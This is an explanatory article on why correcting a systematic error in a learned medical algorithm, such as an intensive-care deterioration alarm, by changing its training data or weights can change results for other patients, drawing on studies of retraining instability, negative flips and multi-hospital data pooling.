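# Side effects of correcting a systematic error in a medical algorithm by changing its training data or weights

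## What is a systematic error in a medical algorithm, and why is it hard to repair?

A medical algorithm is a procedure, now almost always a computer program, that turns patient data into something a clinician can act on, such as a risk score, an alert or a finding marked on a scan. Programmers write some of these procedures by hand as rules, while computers derive others, called learned algorithms, from the records of past patients. A learned algorithm can be wrong in a consistent way, for instance by missing the same disease in the same kind of patient at every hospital that installs it. A manufacturer that discovers such an error often has a legal duty to correct it, and can do so by changing the training data or the numbers inside the algorithm. The correction may also change the results of patients whom the old version judged correctly, and these unplanned changes are its side effects.

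### How a learned alarm works

One example is an intensive-care alarm that tracks a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and laboratory values, and sounds when the patient seems about to deteriorate, for instance from a heart attack or from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, outlined such a monitor in a 2019 discussion paper. *Validation of Continuously Learning AI/ML Systems in Medical Devices* (Martin Haimerl, 2020) uses it as the test case for its analysis.

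To build the alarm, the manufacturer collects records of past intensive-care stays. Each record has a label for whether the patient deteriorated, which is what the model should learn to predict. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. There may be thousands or many millions of them, and they start out arbitrary. A training program feeds in a batch of records, compares the model's scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. Nobody picks the weights one by one, and most have no meaning that a cardiologist could check.

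The finished model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. A person then chooses the threshold, the score above which the alarm sounds.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the manufacturer tests the alarm on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorate (the figures are invented). The alarm sounds for 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. It stays silent for 810 of the 900 patients who remain stable, so its specificity is 90%. More than half of its 170 alarms are still false, because stable patients far outnumber those who deteriorate. Lowering the threshold would detect more of the patients who deteriorate but also cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse.

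Two further measures are calculated from the scores themselves. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rates of deterioration. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 deteriorate. A fault that halved every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but it would ruin the calibration, and an alarm set at 0.6 would never sound. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 such measures in five domains, the last of which, clinical utility, takes account of the consequences of wrong decisions. A correction can improve one measure and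 worsen another, so a claim that a model "got better" should name the measure.

### Errors that have a direction

A systematic error in a medical algorithm recurs in the same direction for an identifiable kind of patient, scanner, site or situation. Random errors follow no pattern. A sensor slips, or a borderline patient scores 0.59 when 0.61 would have triggered the alarm, and the next patient's score is off in the other direction. Adding more records of the same sort will not correct a systematic error, because the new records have the same fault as the old ones.

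Haimerl describes how a systematic error could arise in the intensive-care alarm. Experienced staff often foresee a problem and give a drug early, and the body's reaction to the drug shows up in the recorded data. The same staff label the episode as critical at about the same time, so the model may learn to detect the treatment instead of the illness. A feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. This shortcut causes harm once staff rely on the device and wait for its alarm before giving the drug, because the alarm doesn't sound until the drug's effect appears in the data.

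The invented test figures can show how an average hides this. Suppose 70 of the 100 deteriorating patients received the drug early, and the alarm catches 68 of them but only 12 of the 30 untreated patients. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but sensitivity for untreated patients is 40%. If staff then rely on the device so much that 70 of every 100 deteriorating patients go untreated, overall sensitivity falls to about 57%, even though the algorithm's weights have not changed.

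Errors like this can surface after release when, for example, a nurse complains that the alarm stayed silent while a patient went into shock. Hospitals and manufacturers may also file adverse-event reports to inform the regulator that a device may have harmed someone, and a person reading them may notice that they concern the same kind of patient. Staff notice a false alarm at once, but a missed patient comes to light only if somebody later asks why the device was silent. Reports are also rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices, of which only 36 had adverse events on record. Manufacturers recalled 14 of those 36, compared with 26 of the remaining 655, so the reports do seem to be linked to real problems.

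A subgroup audit is a more deliberate check in which the auditor defines sets of patients in advance, by age, sex, site or treatment, and computes sensitivity and specificity for each. An audit of the alarm would reveal the 40% only if someone thought to separate treated from untreated patients and the records allowed it. Even a clear gap may be hard to interpret. Haimerl points out that it will often be unclear whether a device does worse for one group because the training data were unbalanced or because the disease behaves differently in that group.

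### A bug has a line, a learned error does not

Suppose the alarm were an ordinary program with the written rule "sound if blood pressure is low *or* heart rate is high", and a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". An engineer could reproduce a failure, step through the program to find the mistake, and change that one word. Device makers have often had to make such repairs. Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, classified 342 software failures that had led to recalls between 1983 and 1997, and attributed 43% to faulty logic and 24% to faulty calculation.

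The medication error has no single location in the model, because every score depends on the whole set of weights, and training shaped those weights on all the records together. The same symptom, missing alerts for untreated patients, could also come from labels that staff attached too late, too few untreated patients in the records, a missing laboratory value, or a threshold that is too high for this group. An engineer usually can't tell which of these is the cause by inspecting the weights.

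Haimerl imagines that surveillance of the intensive-care monitor uncovers a systematic deviation. In conventional software, he argues, the manufacturer would simply remove the bug. In a learned system, the deficiency may lie deep in the data or the model, usually without a clear reason, so there is "no dedicated route" to the cause or to the change that would fix it. He adds that changing the data or the model by hand to fix the problem may easily have other side effects.

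These are two separate claims, and he tests neither, since the paper is an analysis of scenarios without an experiment. The first claim perhaps goes too far, because his own medication example shows that a person who knows the ward can sometimes identify the cause. Even when the cause is known, though, each possible repair has a drawback. The manufacturer could withhold the signals that the drug affects, but those probably include blood pressure and heart rate, which the alarm needs for every patient. It could add records of untreated patients, if it can find enough of them in wards where staff treat early. It could also have physicians relabel the episodes from laboratory values, but this would teach the model a slightly different definition of deterioration. Each of these changes affects information that the model also uses for patients it already handles well. Some of those patients may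 become negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The second claim is therefore plausible, but how often such side effects occur and how serious they are would have to be measured.

### Changes were risky before machine learning

Long before learned models, regulators knew that repairing software can introduce defects. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. (The FDA defines a recall as the removal or correction of a marketed product that violates the law, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital.) The agency attributed 242 of the recalls (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced when someone changed the software after its first production and distribution.

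This striking figure is easy to over-read because it covers every sort of change, including new functions as well as repairs, and every defect introduced by a change, including plain mistakes in the new code. Wallace and Kuhn's "change impact" category is much narrower. It covers changes that caused additional problems, and it holds only 6% of their failures. They classed a wrong alteration to a counting routine as "calculation" if it caused no problems elsewhere. The 6% is closer to what "side effect" means, though probably too low, because Wallace and Kuhn had only brief descriptions from manufacturers and often could not trace a fault to its source. Neither figure gives the share of changes that go wrong, since nobody counted the successful changes.

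*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) tracked 373 high-risk devices, such as implants, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2019, and more than 10,000 later modifications to them. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%). This does not show that modifications cause recalls, since a device used in many hospitals may have more of both. About two thirds of the modifications also concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilisation, which have little to do with software.

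The FDA's reasoning also applies to learned models. Its 2002 guidance warns that a seemingly small local change may affect the whole system, so the developer should run regression tests, which check that "unchanged but vulnerable portions" of the software still work. An engineer can usually identify those portions in a hand-written program, but retraining a model (fitting it again on changed data) can change every weight, leaving no portion unchanged.

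### What recalls of AI devices can and cannot show

A modern version of the FDA's count, restricted to learned models, would be useful, but the nearest candidates fall short of it. In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 were due to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

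The letter shows that AI devices produce wrong measurements often enough to matter, and that problems tend to appear early. It does not count failed corrections. For recalls due to diagnostic errors, the dataset does not distinguish faults present from the first day from faults introduced by an update. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so the dataset would miss a manufacturer that shipped a corrected model, found a new error and replaced the model again without labelling the update a recall.

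Some "AI devices" are recalled for reasons other than a faulty model. The reasons that *Benefit-Risk Reporting* lists for its 113 recalls include low battery life and a locking mechanism that prevented scanning, although 85 of the recalls involved software.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, come closer to answering the question because they sorted 162 recalls by root cause. Software design was the most common cause, with 68 recalls (42%). Changes caused 11 (7%), and only seven of those involved changes to software. The difference between this share and the FDA's 79% does not show that updates have become safer. The FDA determined when a defect had entered the software, whereas Chen and colleagues used the cause category in the recall record, where a defect introduced by an update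 may well be listed under "software design". In another 37 cases, the manufacturer was still investigating. Public recall data therefore do not show how often corrections cause harm, and better evidence has to come from experiments that compare a model before and after a deliberate change.

### The possible corrections

A manufacturer can correct the error in several ways, which differ in how many patients they can affect. Changing the alarm threshold leaves the scores unchanged, but it would work poorly for the medication error. Untreated patients score low, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also trigger alarms for a great many stable patients. Retraining addresses the cause more directly, but it could also make more of the algorithm's other results worse. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the old weights, usually with a small new dataset. Model editing changes selected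 weights or internal signals without retraining the whole model.

| Correction | What changes | Example in the intensive-care alarm | Whose results can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the alarm sounds | Lower it from 0.6 to 0.5 | Patients who score between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Recalibration | The conversion of scores into probabilities | Turn 0.3 into 0.2 where only 20% of such patients deteriorate | Potentially every patient's probability; alarms change only for those who cross the threshold |
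| Data | The training records, followed by retraining | Add patients who deteriorated before anyone gave the drug | Potentially any patient |
| Labels | The answers attached to the records, followed by retraining | Define deterioration by a laboratory value instead of a staff note | Potentially any patient |
| Inputs | The variables that the model receives, followed by retraining | Withhold a signal that carries the trace of the drug | Potentially any patient |
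| Weights | The model's numbers, through fine-tuning or model editing | Fine-tune on a few hundred untreated patients | Untreated patients by intention, others by accident |
| Added rule | A written instruction outside the model | Always sound below a set blood pressure, whatever the score | Only patients who meet the rule's condition |

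## Why does a correction change the results of patients it was not meant for?

Retraining can change the scores of patients whom the manufacturer meant to leave alone. One reason is that a model applies the same weights to everyone, so changing a weight to help one group also changes the scores of the others. Another is that many sets of weights can fit a flexible model's training records about equally well, so retraining may produce a different set even on the same data.

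### One weight shared by two groups

Suppose a model predicts a severity score y from a laboratory value x using the formula y = wx, where w is its only weight. Its training data contain 90 patients in group A, who have x = 1 and a true severity of 1, and 10 patients in group B, who have x = 2 and a true severity of 4. The predictions are correct for group A when w = 1 and for group B when w = 2, so no single weight is correct for both groups.

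Least squares, a standard fitting method, picks the weight that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For this model, that weight is the sum of x times y over all patients, divided by the sum of x squared:

w = (90 × 1 + 10 × 8) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 4) = 170 / 130 ≈ 1.31

The model therefore gives group A a score of 1.31, which is 0.31 too high, and group B a score of 2.62, which is 1.38 too low. Group B's error is systematic, and adding more records in the same 90-to-10 mix would not change the weight.

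If the manufacturer notices the problem and adds 40 more B patients, the weight becomes 490 / 290, or about 1.69. Group B's error falls by more than half, while group A's more than doubles.

| B patients in the training data | Weight | Group B's score is too low by | Group A's score is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 410 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

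Group A's scores become less accurate because they depend on the same weight as group B's, even though the new records are accurate and the program has no bug. The old weight already gave the smallest possible sum of squared errors for the original 100 patients, so changing it raises that sum, from 27.7 to 46.7. The correction may still be right, depending on how many B patients the hospital treats and how much harm an underestimate does compared with an overestimate, but the formula includes neither of these factors.

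### When more weights help

A second adjustable number removes the conflict. The formula y = 3x − 2 gives group A a score of 1 and group B a score of 4, both correct. Adding 40 or 4,000 more B patients would not change the formula, because it already fits both groups exactly. A neural network, which passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums, has thousands or millions of weights and can come close to using a separate formula for each kind of patient. This is why adding data to a large model can sometimes help one group with little harm to the rest.

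Adding weights helps only if the inputs distinguish the groups. Suppose B patients also had x = 1. Every formula would then give all patients the same score, and the best score would be their average severity, 1.3. The 40 extra B patients would raise that average to 2.07, so the correction would again make group A's scores less accurate, however many weights the model had. In the intensive-care alarm, a network could learn separate patterns for treated and untreated patients only if something in the records indicated who had received the drug.

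The model also needs enough B patients to learn group B's formula. Real measurements are noisy, so ten patients may be too few. Developers also limit a model's flexibility, because a model that can fit every record exactly will memorise chance variation. Most medical models therefore fall between the two invented formulas, with weights that are partly shared.

A flexible model can fit both groups in more than one way. The formulas y = 3x − 2 and y = x² both give group A (x = 1) a score of 1 and group B (x = 2) a score of 4, but for a patient with x = 3 the first predicts 7 and the second predicts 9. The formula 3x − 2 + k(x − 1)(x − 2) is correct for both groups for any value of k, so infinitely many formulas fit. Tests on A and B patients cannot show which formula the training program has found, and a patient with x = 3 may get a different score each time somebody retrains the model.

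### Many models fit the same records

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (records from the same source that the developer didn't use for training). They acknowledge that the idea is older, and compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Their contribution was to look for its effects in working systems, including medical imaging and prediction from health records.

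D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which a model does well on its training data by relying on a shortcut. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Two models trained in the same way on such data should have the same fault. But D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal held-out accuracy often behaved differently in stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs or groups of patients. This happened even when the models differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, and some of these models had learned different shortcuts.

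A manufacturer that retrains a model to remove one shortcut could therefore produce a model that relies on another. The usual test on held-out data might not reveal the new shortcut.

### How much changes when the data stay the same

Training is partly random. The weights start from random values, and the program draws records in random batches. Many programs also switch off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, and parallel processors finish their tasks in an unpredictable order. Researchers can measure the combined effect by training the same model repeatedly on the same data.

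In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) used the Stanford health records of 1.58 million people to train models that predicted each month whether a patient would have an emergency admission within 30 days, or an admission for diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For each of these four tasks, they trained a neural network ten times, changing only the random seed. They did the same with logistic regression, a simpler model that multiplies each input by one weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

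Runs with nearly the same overall performance ranked patients differently. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of patient pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For diabetes admissions, the network's tau averaged 0.59, so two runs disagreed on roughly one pair in five. Logistic regression's tau was 0.91, so its runs disagreed on about one pair in twenty. The two methods were much closer for emergency admissions, with a tau of 0.93 for the network and 0.96 for logistic regression.

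The diabetes result is the extreme case. Only 701 of the five million predictions available for developing that model had a positive label, so the network had little to learn from. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because COPD admissions were almost as rare, yet the network's runs agreed slightly better with each other than those of logistic regression did (0.95 against 0.93).

Such reshuffling matters most when a hospital can help only the patients at the top of a list. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues considered a care manager who contacts the patients with the highest risk, and found that shorter lists overlapped less from run to run. For a list of 30, the share of men and women varied by 10 percentage points, or three places, across the ten runs of the emergency network. A manufacturer that has just retrained its model to treat women more fairly could easily mistake a shift of that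 size for the effect of its correction.

New records are another source of variation. Miller and Blume (2026) separated their effect from that of the seed in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They trained each model 100 times, either on a fresh sample of patients each time or on one fixed sample with different seeds, and compared the predictions for the same 10,000 test patients. They used samples of 500 and 5,000, first with simulated patients whose true risk was known, and then with records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks.

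In the simulation, all the models had nearly the same accuracy, between 72% and 74% with fresh samples of 500, but their predictions for individual patients differed much more. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the table shows the width of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's 100 predictions.

| Model and training sample | New seed only | Fresh sample of patients |
|---|---|---|
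| Logistic regression, 500 patients | 0 points | 26 points |
| Larger neural network, 500 patients | 14 points | 49 points |
| Logistic regression, 5,000 patients | 0 points | 8 points |
| Larger neural network, 5,000 patients | 9 points | 15 points |

With 500 patients, the seed alone produced little more than a quarter of the spread, so Miller and Blume overstate its effect there when they describe it as comparable to that of a new training sample. Their description fits better with 5,000 patients, because more data reduced the effect of the sample much faster than the effect of the seed.

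The zeros in the table depend on the fitting method. Logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution, and the method used for those rows finds it every time. When Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression with random batches instead, changing only the seed moved the predictions by 8 to 11 points, probably because each run stopped at a slightly different place near the best solution. Retraining can therefore add noise even when there is only one best model.

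A patient's score can vary widely between versions of a model without changing the decision about their care. In the simulation, the decision threshold was about 53%, and patients far from it almost never crossed it. For patients with a true risk of 50% to 60%, two of the larger networks trained on the same 500 patients disagreed about the decision 8% of the time, and two trained on different samples disagreed 40% of the time. In GUSTO-I, where 7% of patients died within 30 days, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. But much of this variation was in the scores of high-risk patients, which stayed well above the threshold of about 7% in every version.

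### A series of updates in childhood diabetes

Manufacturers usually retrain a model because they have new data, so experiments that vary only the random seed cover only part of what happens in practice. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of updates in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using about 11,300 patient-weeks of glucose-monitor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their logistic regression models predicted whether a patient would have more than three severe episodes of high blood sugar in a week, where an episode meant at least three hours above 250 mg/dL.

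Bilionis and colleagues divided each of their four datasets into six batches by date and compared four policies: retraining on all past data, on a random subset of it, on the latest batch only, or not at all. The first two gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, and the other two gave 0.59 to 0.62. A manufacturer that never updates its model may therefore avoid new errors of this kind but keep a less accurate model.

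From one version to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions changed. The study counts any changed prediction as a "flip", including changes from wrong to right, so the share of new errors must be smaller. Bilionis and colleagues also examined sets of models that performed nearly as well as the best available. When retrained on all past data, two models from such a set disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. Two models can therefore perform about equally well and still disagree much more than successive versions did. The disagreement would probably be smaller for a stronger model, since an AUROC of 0.65 implies that many patients with and without the outcome receive similar scores.

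The changes affected some groups more than others. Bilionis and colleagues called a patient unstable if more than 20% of that patient's predictions flipped between versions. By this definition, 4.2% of older children were unstable, compared with 1.3% of younger ones, as were 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The difference between girls (5.2%) and boys (4.2%) was smaller. They saw similar patterns in several of the datasets and concluded that instability mostly affects groups that are already vulnerable. But no dataset had more than 181 participants, so some of these gaps may be due to one or two children.

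### Counting the errors fixed and the errors made

An overall error rate can't reveal any of this, because it combines two numbers that a manufacturer needs to know separately. Suppose the old version of a model is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A correction fixes 500 of those errors and makes 300 new ones:

1,000 − 500 + 300 = 800

If a correction reduces the number of errors from 1,000 to 800, the net improvement of 200 is the number of old errors fixed minus the number of new errors made. The correction could have fixed 200 errors and made no new ones, or fixed all 1,000 and made 800 new ones. In the second case, every remaining error would affect a patient whom the old version had judged correctly.

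Yan, Xiong and colleagues proposed the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) to make the new errors visible. It is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. In the example, it is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.

They measured it on a standard collection of everyday photographs, which a model must sort into 1,000 categories. Two large networks that differed only in their starting weights each classified 78.3% of the photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. The next table shows the results of three of their other experiments as counts per 10,000 photographs. The same-data experiment started from a different old model than the other two.

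| Update | Errors before | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the same photographs | 3,024 | 639 | 644 | 3,029 |
| Train from scratch on twice as many | 2,858 | 891 | 398 | 2,365 |
| Fine-tune the old model on twice as many | 2,858 | 694 | 328 | 2,492 |

Retraining on the same photographs changed the total number of errors by only five, but it replaced more than 600 old errors with new ones. Fine-tuning from the old weights caused fewer new errors than starting from scratch, but it also fixed fewer of the old ones. These figures shouldn't be applied to medicine, since a task with 1,000 categories offers many more ways to be wrong than an alarm that either sounds or stays silent. In both cases, though, the total can barely change while new errors replace old ones.

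The negative flip rate can obscure newly missed patients when a condition is rare, as is often the case in medicine. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients deteriorate, and the new version of an alarm misses 50 of them whom the old version caught. These flips add only 0.5 percentage points to the negative flip rate, but they lower the alarm's sensitivity by 5 percentage points. A manufacturer should therefore count newly missed patients separately from new false alarms.

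### Flips in a ranking

Some models have no fixed threshold. An emergency department may use risk scores to decide whom to see first, and how far down the list the staff get depends on how busy they are. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) adapts the counting of flips to such models. It uses the same pairs as AUROC, each made up of a patient with the outcome and a patient without it, and a pair is ordered correctly if the patient with the outcome gets the higher score. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the pairs ordered correctly by the old version that the new version also orders correctly.

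Their worked example has 11 patients who form 30 pairs. The old version orders 26 pairs correctly and the new version 28, so the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. Of the 26 pairs, 25 remain correct, which gives a compatibility of 25/26, or 0.96. The update has thus repaired three pairs and broken one, and the gain in AUROC is again the difference between repairs and new errors. (The denominators differ. Compatibility is a share of what the old version got right, whereas the negative flip rate is a share of all cases.)

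An update can change how a model ranks many patients even if its AUROC is good both before and after. Ötles and colleagues show that compatibility, the share of patient pairs ordered correctly by the old version that the new version also orders correctly, cannot fall below (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC. If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82, this minimum is 0.775, so the new version could reverse up to 22.5% of the pairs that the old one ordered correctly.

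Real updates stayed well above the minimum. Ötles and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, then updated them with data from more patients, and repeated this 40 times. The average compatibility was 0.947, so the updates reversed about 5% of the pairs that the original models had ordered correctly. An ordinary update might do somewhat worse, because they chose each of the 40 from 150 candidates, using a score that weighted compatibility and AUROC equally. When they also rewarded compatibility during training, the average rose to 0.966. They say nobody yet knows what value would be good enough for clinicians.

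Neither rank-based compatibility nor a count of negative flips can replace the other. If a manufacturer lowers the threshold of the intensive-care alarm from 0.6 to 0.5, the order of the patients stays the same, so rank-based compatibility is 1, the highest possible value. But every stable patient with a score between 0.5 and 0.6 now sets off a false alarm, which counts as a negative flip.

### Plain retraining as the baseline

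Retraining produces flips by itself, so a count of negative flips after a correction can't show how many the correction caused. Suppose a manufacturer adds records of untreated patients to the alarm's training data, retrains the model, and finds 300 negative flips among 10,000 test patients. If retraining on the old data with a new seed produces 280, nearly all of the 300 would probably have occurred without the correction. If it produces 20, the correction probably caused most of the 300. This comparison isn't needed after changing a threshold or adding a rule, because the model's weights stay the same.

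One retraining of each kind is a weak basis for this judgement, because the count varies from run to run. A manufacturer that trains ten models on the old data and ten on the corrected data can compare them patient by patient. If only one of the old-data models misses a patient but nine of the corrected models do, the correction has probably harmed that patient. If four models of each kind miss a patient, that patient has a score close to the threshold or an unusual record, and would be at risk in any update. The danger is real in both cases, but the first requires the manufacturer to reconsider the data it added, while the second requires a more stable way of training.

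The baseline should also match the correction in everything except its purpose. If the correction fine-tunes the old model, the baseline should too, since Yan and colleagues found fewer negative flips with fine-tuning than with training from scratch. If the correction adds 300 records of untreated patients, a useful second baseline adds 300 ordinary records. A baseline that changes only the seed would show too little change, because in Miller and Blume's simulation a fresh sample of patients changed the networks' predictions much more than a new seed did.

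## What happens when data are added or rebalanced to correct an error?

If a model is wrong about one kind of patient, an obvious correction is to train it on more patients of that kind. The manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm could collect records of untreated patients from other hospitals, or count each untreated patient in its own records several times. It could also give the model a new input, such as a laboratory result, that separates the patients it confuses. Researchers have tried all three kinds of correction on stored hospital records and found side effects in each case.

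### Fine-tuning for a new hospital

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the chest that makes a lung collapse, and radiologists can see it on an X-ray. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained neural networks to detect it at three American hospitals: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). For each hospital they trained five networks that differed only in the random seed and averaged their outputs to reduce random variation from retraining. They then fine-tuned each hospital's detector on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals and tested it at both the original hospital and the new one.

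| Original hospital | New hospital | AUROC at the new hospital | AUROC at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

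On average, the detectors gained 0.075 at the new hospital and lost 0.176 at the original one. After fine-tuning for the NIH, the Beth Israel detector ranked a Beth Israel patient with a pneumothorax above one without in 61 of 100 pairs, down from 88.

Forgetting the original hospital can't fully explain this loss. A detector trained only on Beth Israel's X-rays scored 0.799 at Stanford. The Stanford detector scored 0.688 there after fine-tuning on Beth Israel's X-rays, although it was first trained on thousands of Stanford images. All six rows show the same pattern. Fine-tuning changed every weight for a fixed number of steps on a small dataset, so it may have fitted the weights too closely to quirks in the new hospital's images. The update also didn't include any images from the original hospital, which would have limited how far the weights moved. The experiment shows how much damage a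 simple update can do, but a more careful one might do much less.

Manufacturers rarely report such updates. Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public files on 416 AI devices up to July 2023 and found that 101 had received at least one update, most often to add a new task, such as finding fractures in more bones. Manufacturers reported retraining only six devices on new data, and gave a figure for the amount of data for only three of those. Another 22 devices had model changes that the files don't specify, so more than six may have been retrained.

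### Pooling records from several hospitals

A manufacturer can avoid the worst of these side effects by training on the old and new records together. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested that approach with models that predict death in intensive care. They took 1,500 training records from each of 12 American hospitals, added one hospital's records to another's, and measured the effect on 400 test patients from the hospital the model was meant for.

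Adding hospital 443's records to the training data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. More records usually help because they reduce the effect of chance variation. But if the added hospital has different patients, equipment or habits, the model also learns patterns that don't hold at the original hospital.

Shen and colleagues tried to predict which hospitals' data would improve a model. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of two hospitals a record came from, and treated the hospitals as similar if the classifier could not reliably distinguish them. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same number of records from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842.

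This measure is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in performance across all pairs of hospitals was -0.30, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation. It still did better than differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates, none of which correlated significantly with the change. The effect also varied by model, and with one type of neural network, data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved predictions at hospital 443.

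Accuracy fell for some patients even when overall AUROC improved. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-served subgroup from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attributed the fall to small samples. With 400 test patients, a subgroup may be so small that a few changed predictions would produce either result. A manufacturer that adds a hospital's data to help a poorly served group would need many more test patients from that group to know whether it had succeeded.

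### When the hospital becomes a shortcut

Pooling can also create a shortcut that neither hospital's records contained on their own. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 800 show pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000, of which 100 do (invented figures). A network that only recognised the hospital could label every image from A "pneumonia" and every image from B "no pneumonia". It would correctly label 800 + 900 = 1,700 of the 2,000 images, or 85%. Because training adjusts the network to reduce errors, it pushes the network strongly towards recognising hospital A's images.

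Most networks would combine this shortcut with real signs of disease. Suppose a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At hospital A, the odds of pneumonia are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the image, and the shadow raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. At hospital B, the shadow raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 31%. A model trained only at hospital A would give a patient with the shadow a 94% probability of pneumonia at either hospital. Once the manufacturer adds hospital B's records, the estimate for such a patient at B drops to 31%, and a device that reports pneumonia above 50% no longer reports it.

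The 31% is an accurate probability for hospital B, so a lower threshold there would solve part of the problem. But the network may also rely on which hospital a patient came from instead of learning subtler signs of pneumonia. If a third hospital uses the same scanner as hospital A, its patients will get high scores even if pneumonia is rare among them.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for this effect in four public collections of chest X-rays. The share of images with pneumonia ranges from 1.3% to 6.8% across the collections, and the share with oedema (fluid in the lungs) from 1.2% to 26.0%. They trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They divided patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and measured accuracy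 in the group where it was lowest.

Adding images lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses (43%). Compton and colleagues had expected it to rise, because the added images came from one of the hospitals where they tested the model. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for those for whom that guess would be wrong, as would happen if the network used the hospital as a shortcut. For most diagnoses, the harm was greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital, which fits the example above.

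The shortcut is hard to remove from the images. When Compton and colleagues gave a network only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray, it correctly identified which of four hospitals the X-ray came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Deleting the hospital's name or a marker in the corner would therefore not be enough.

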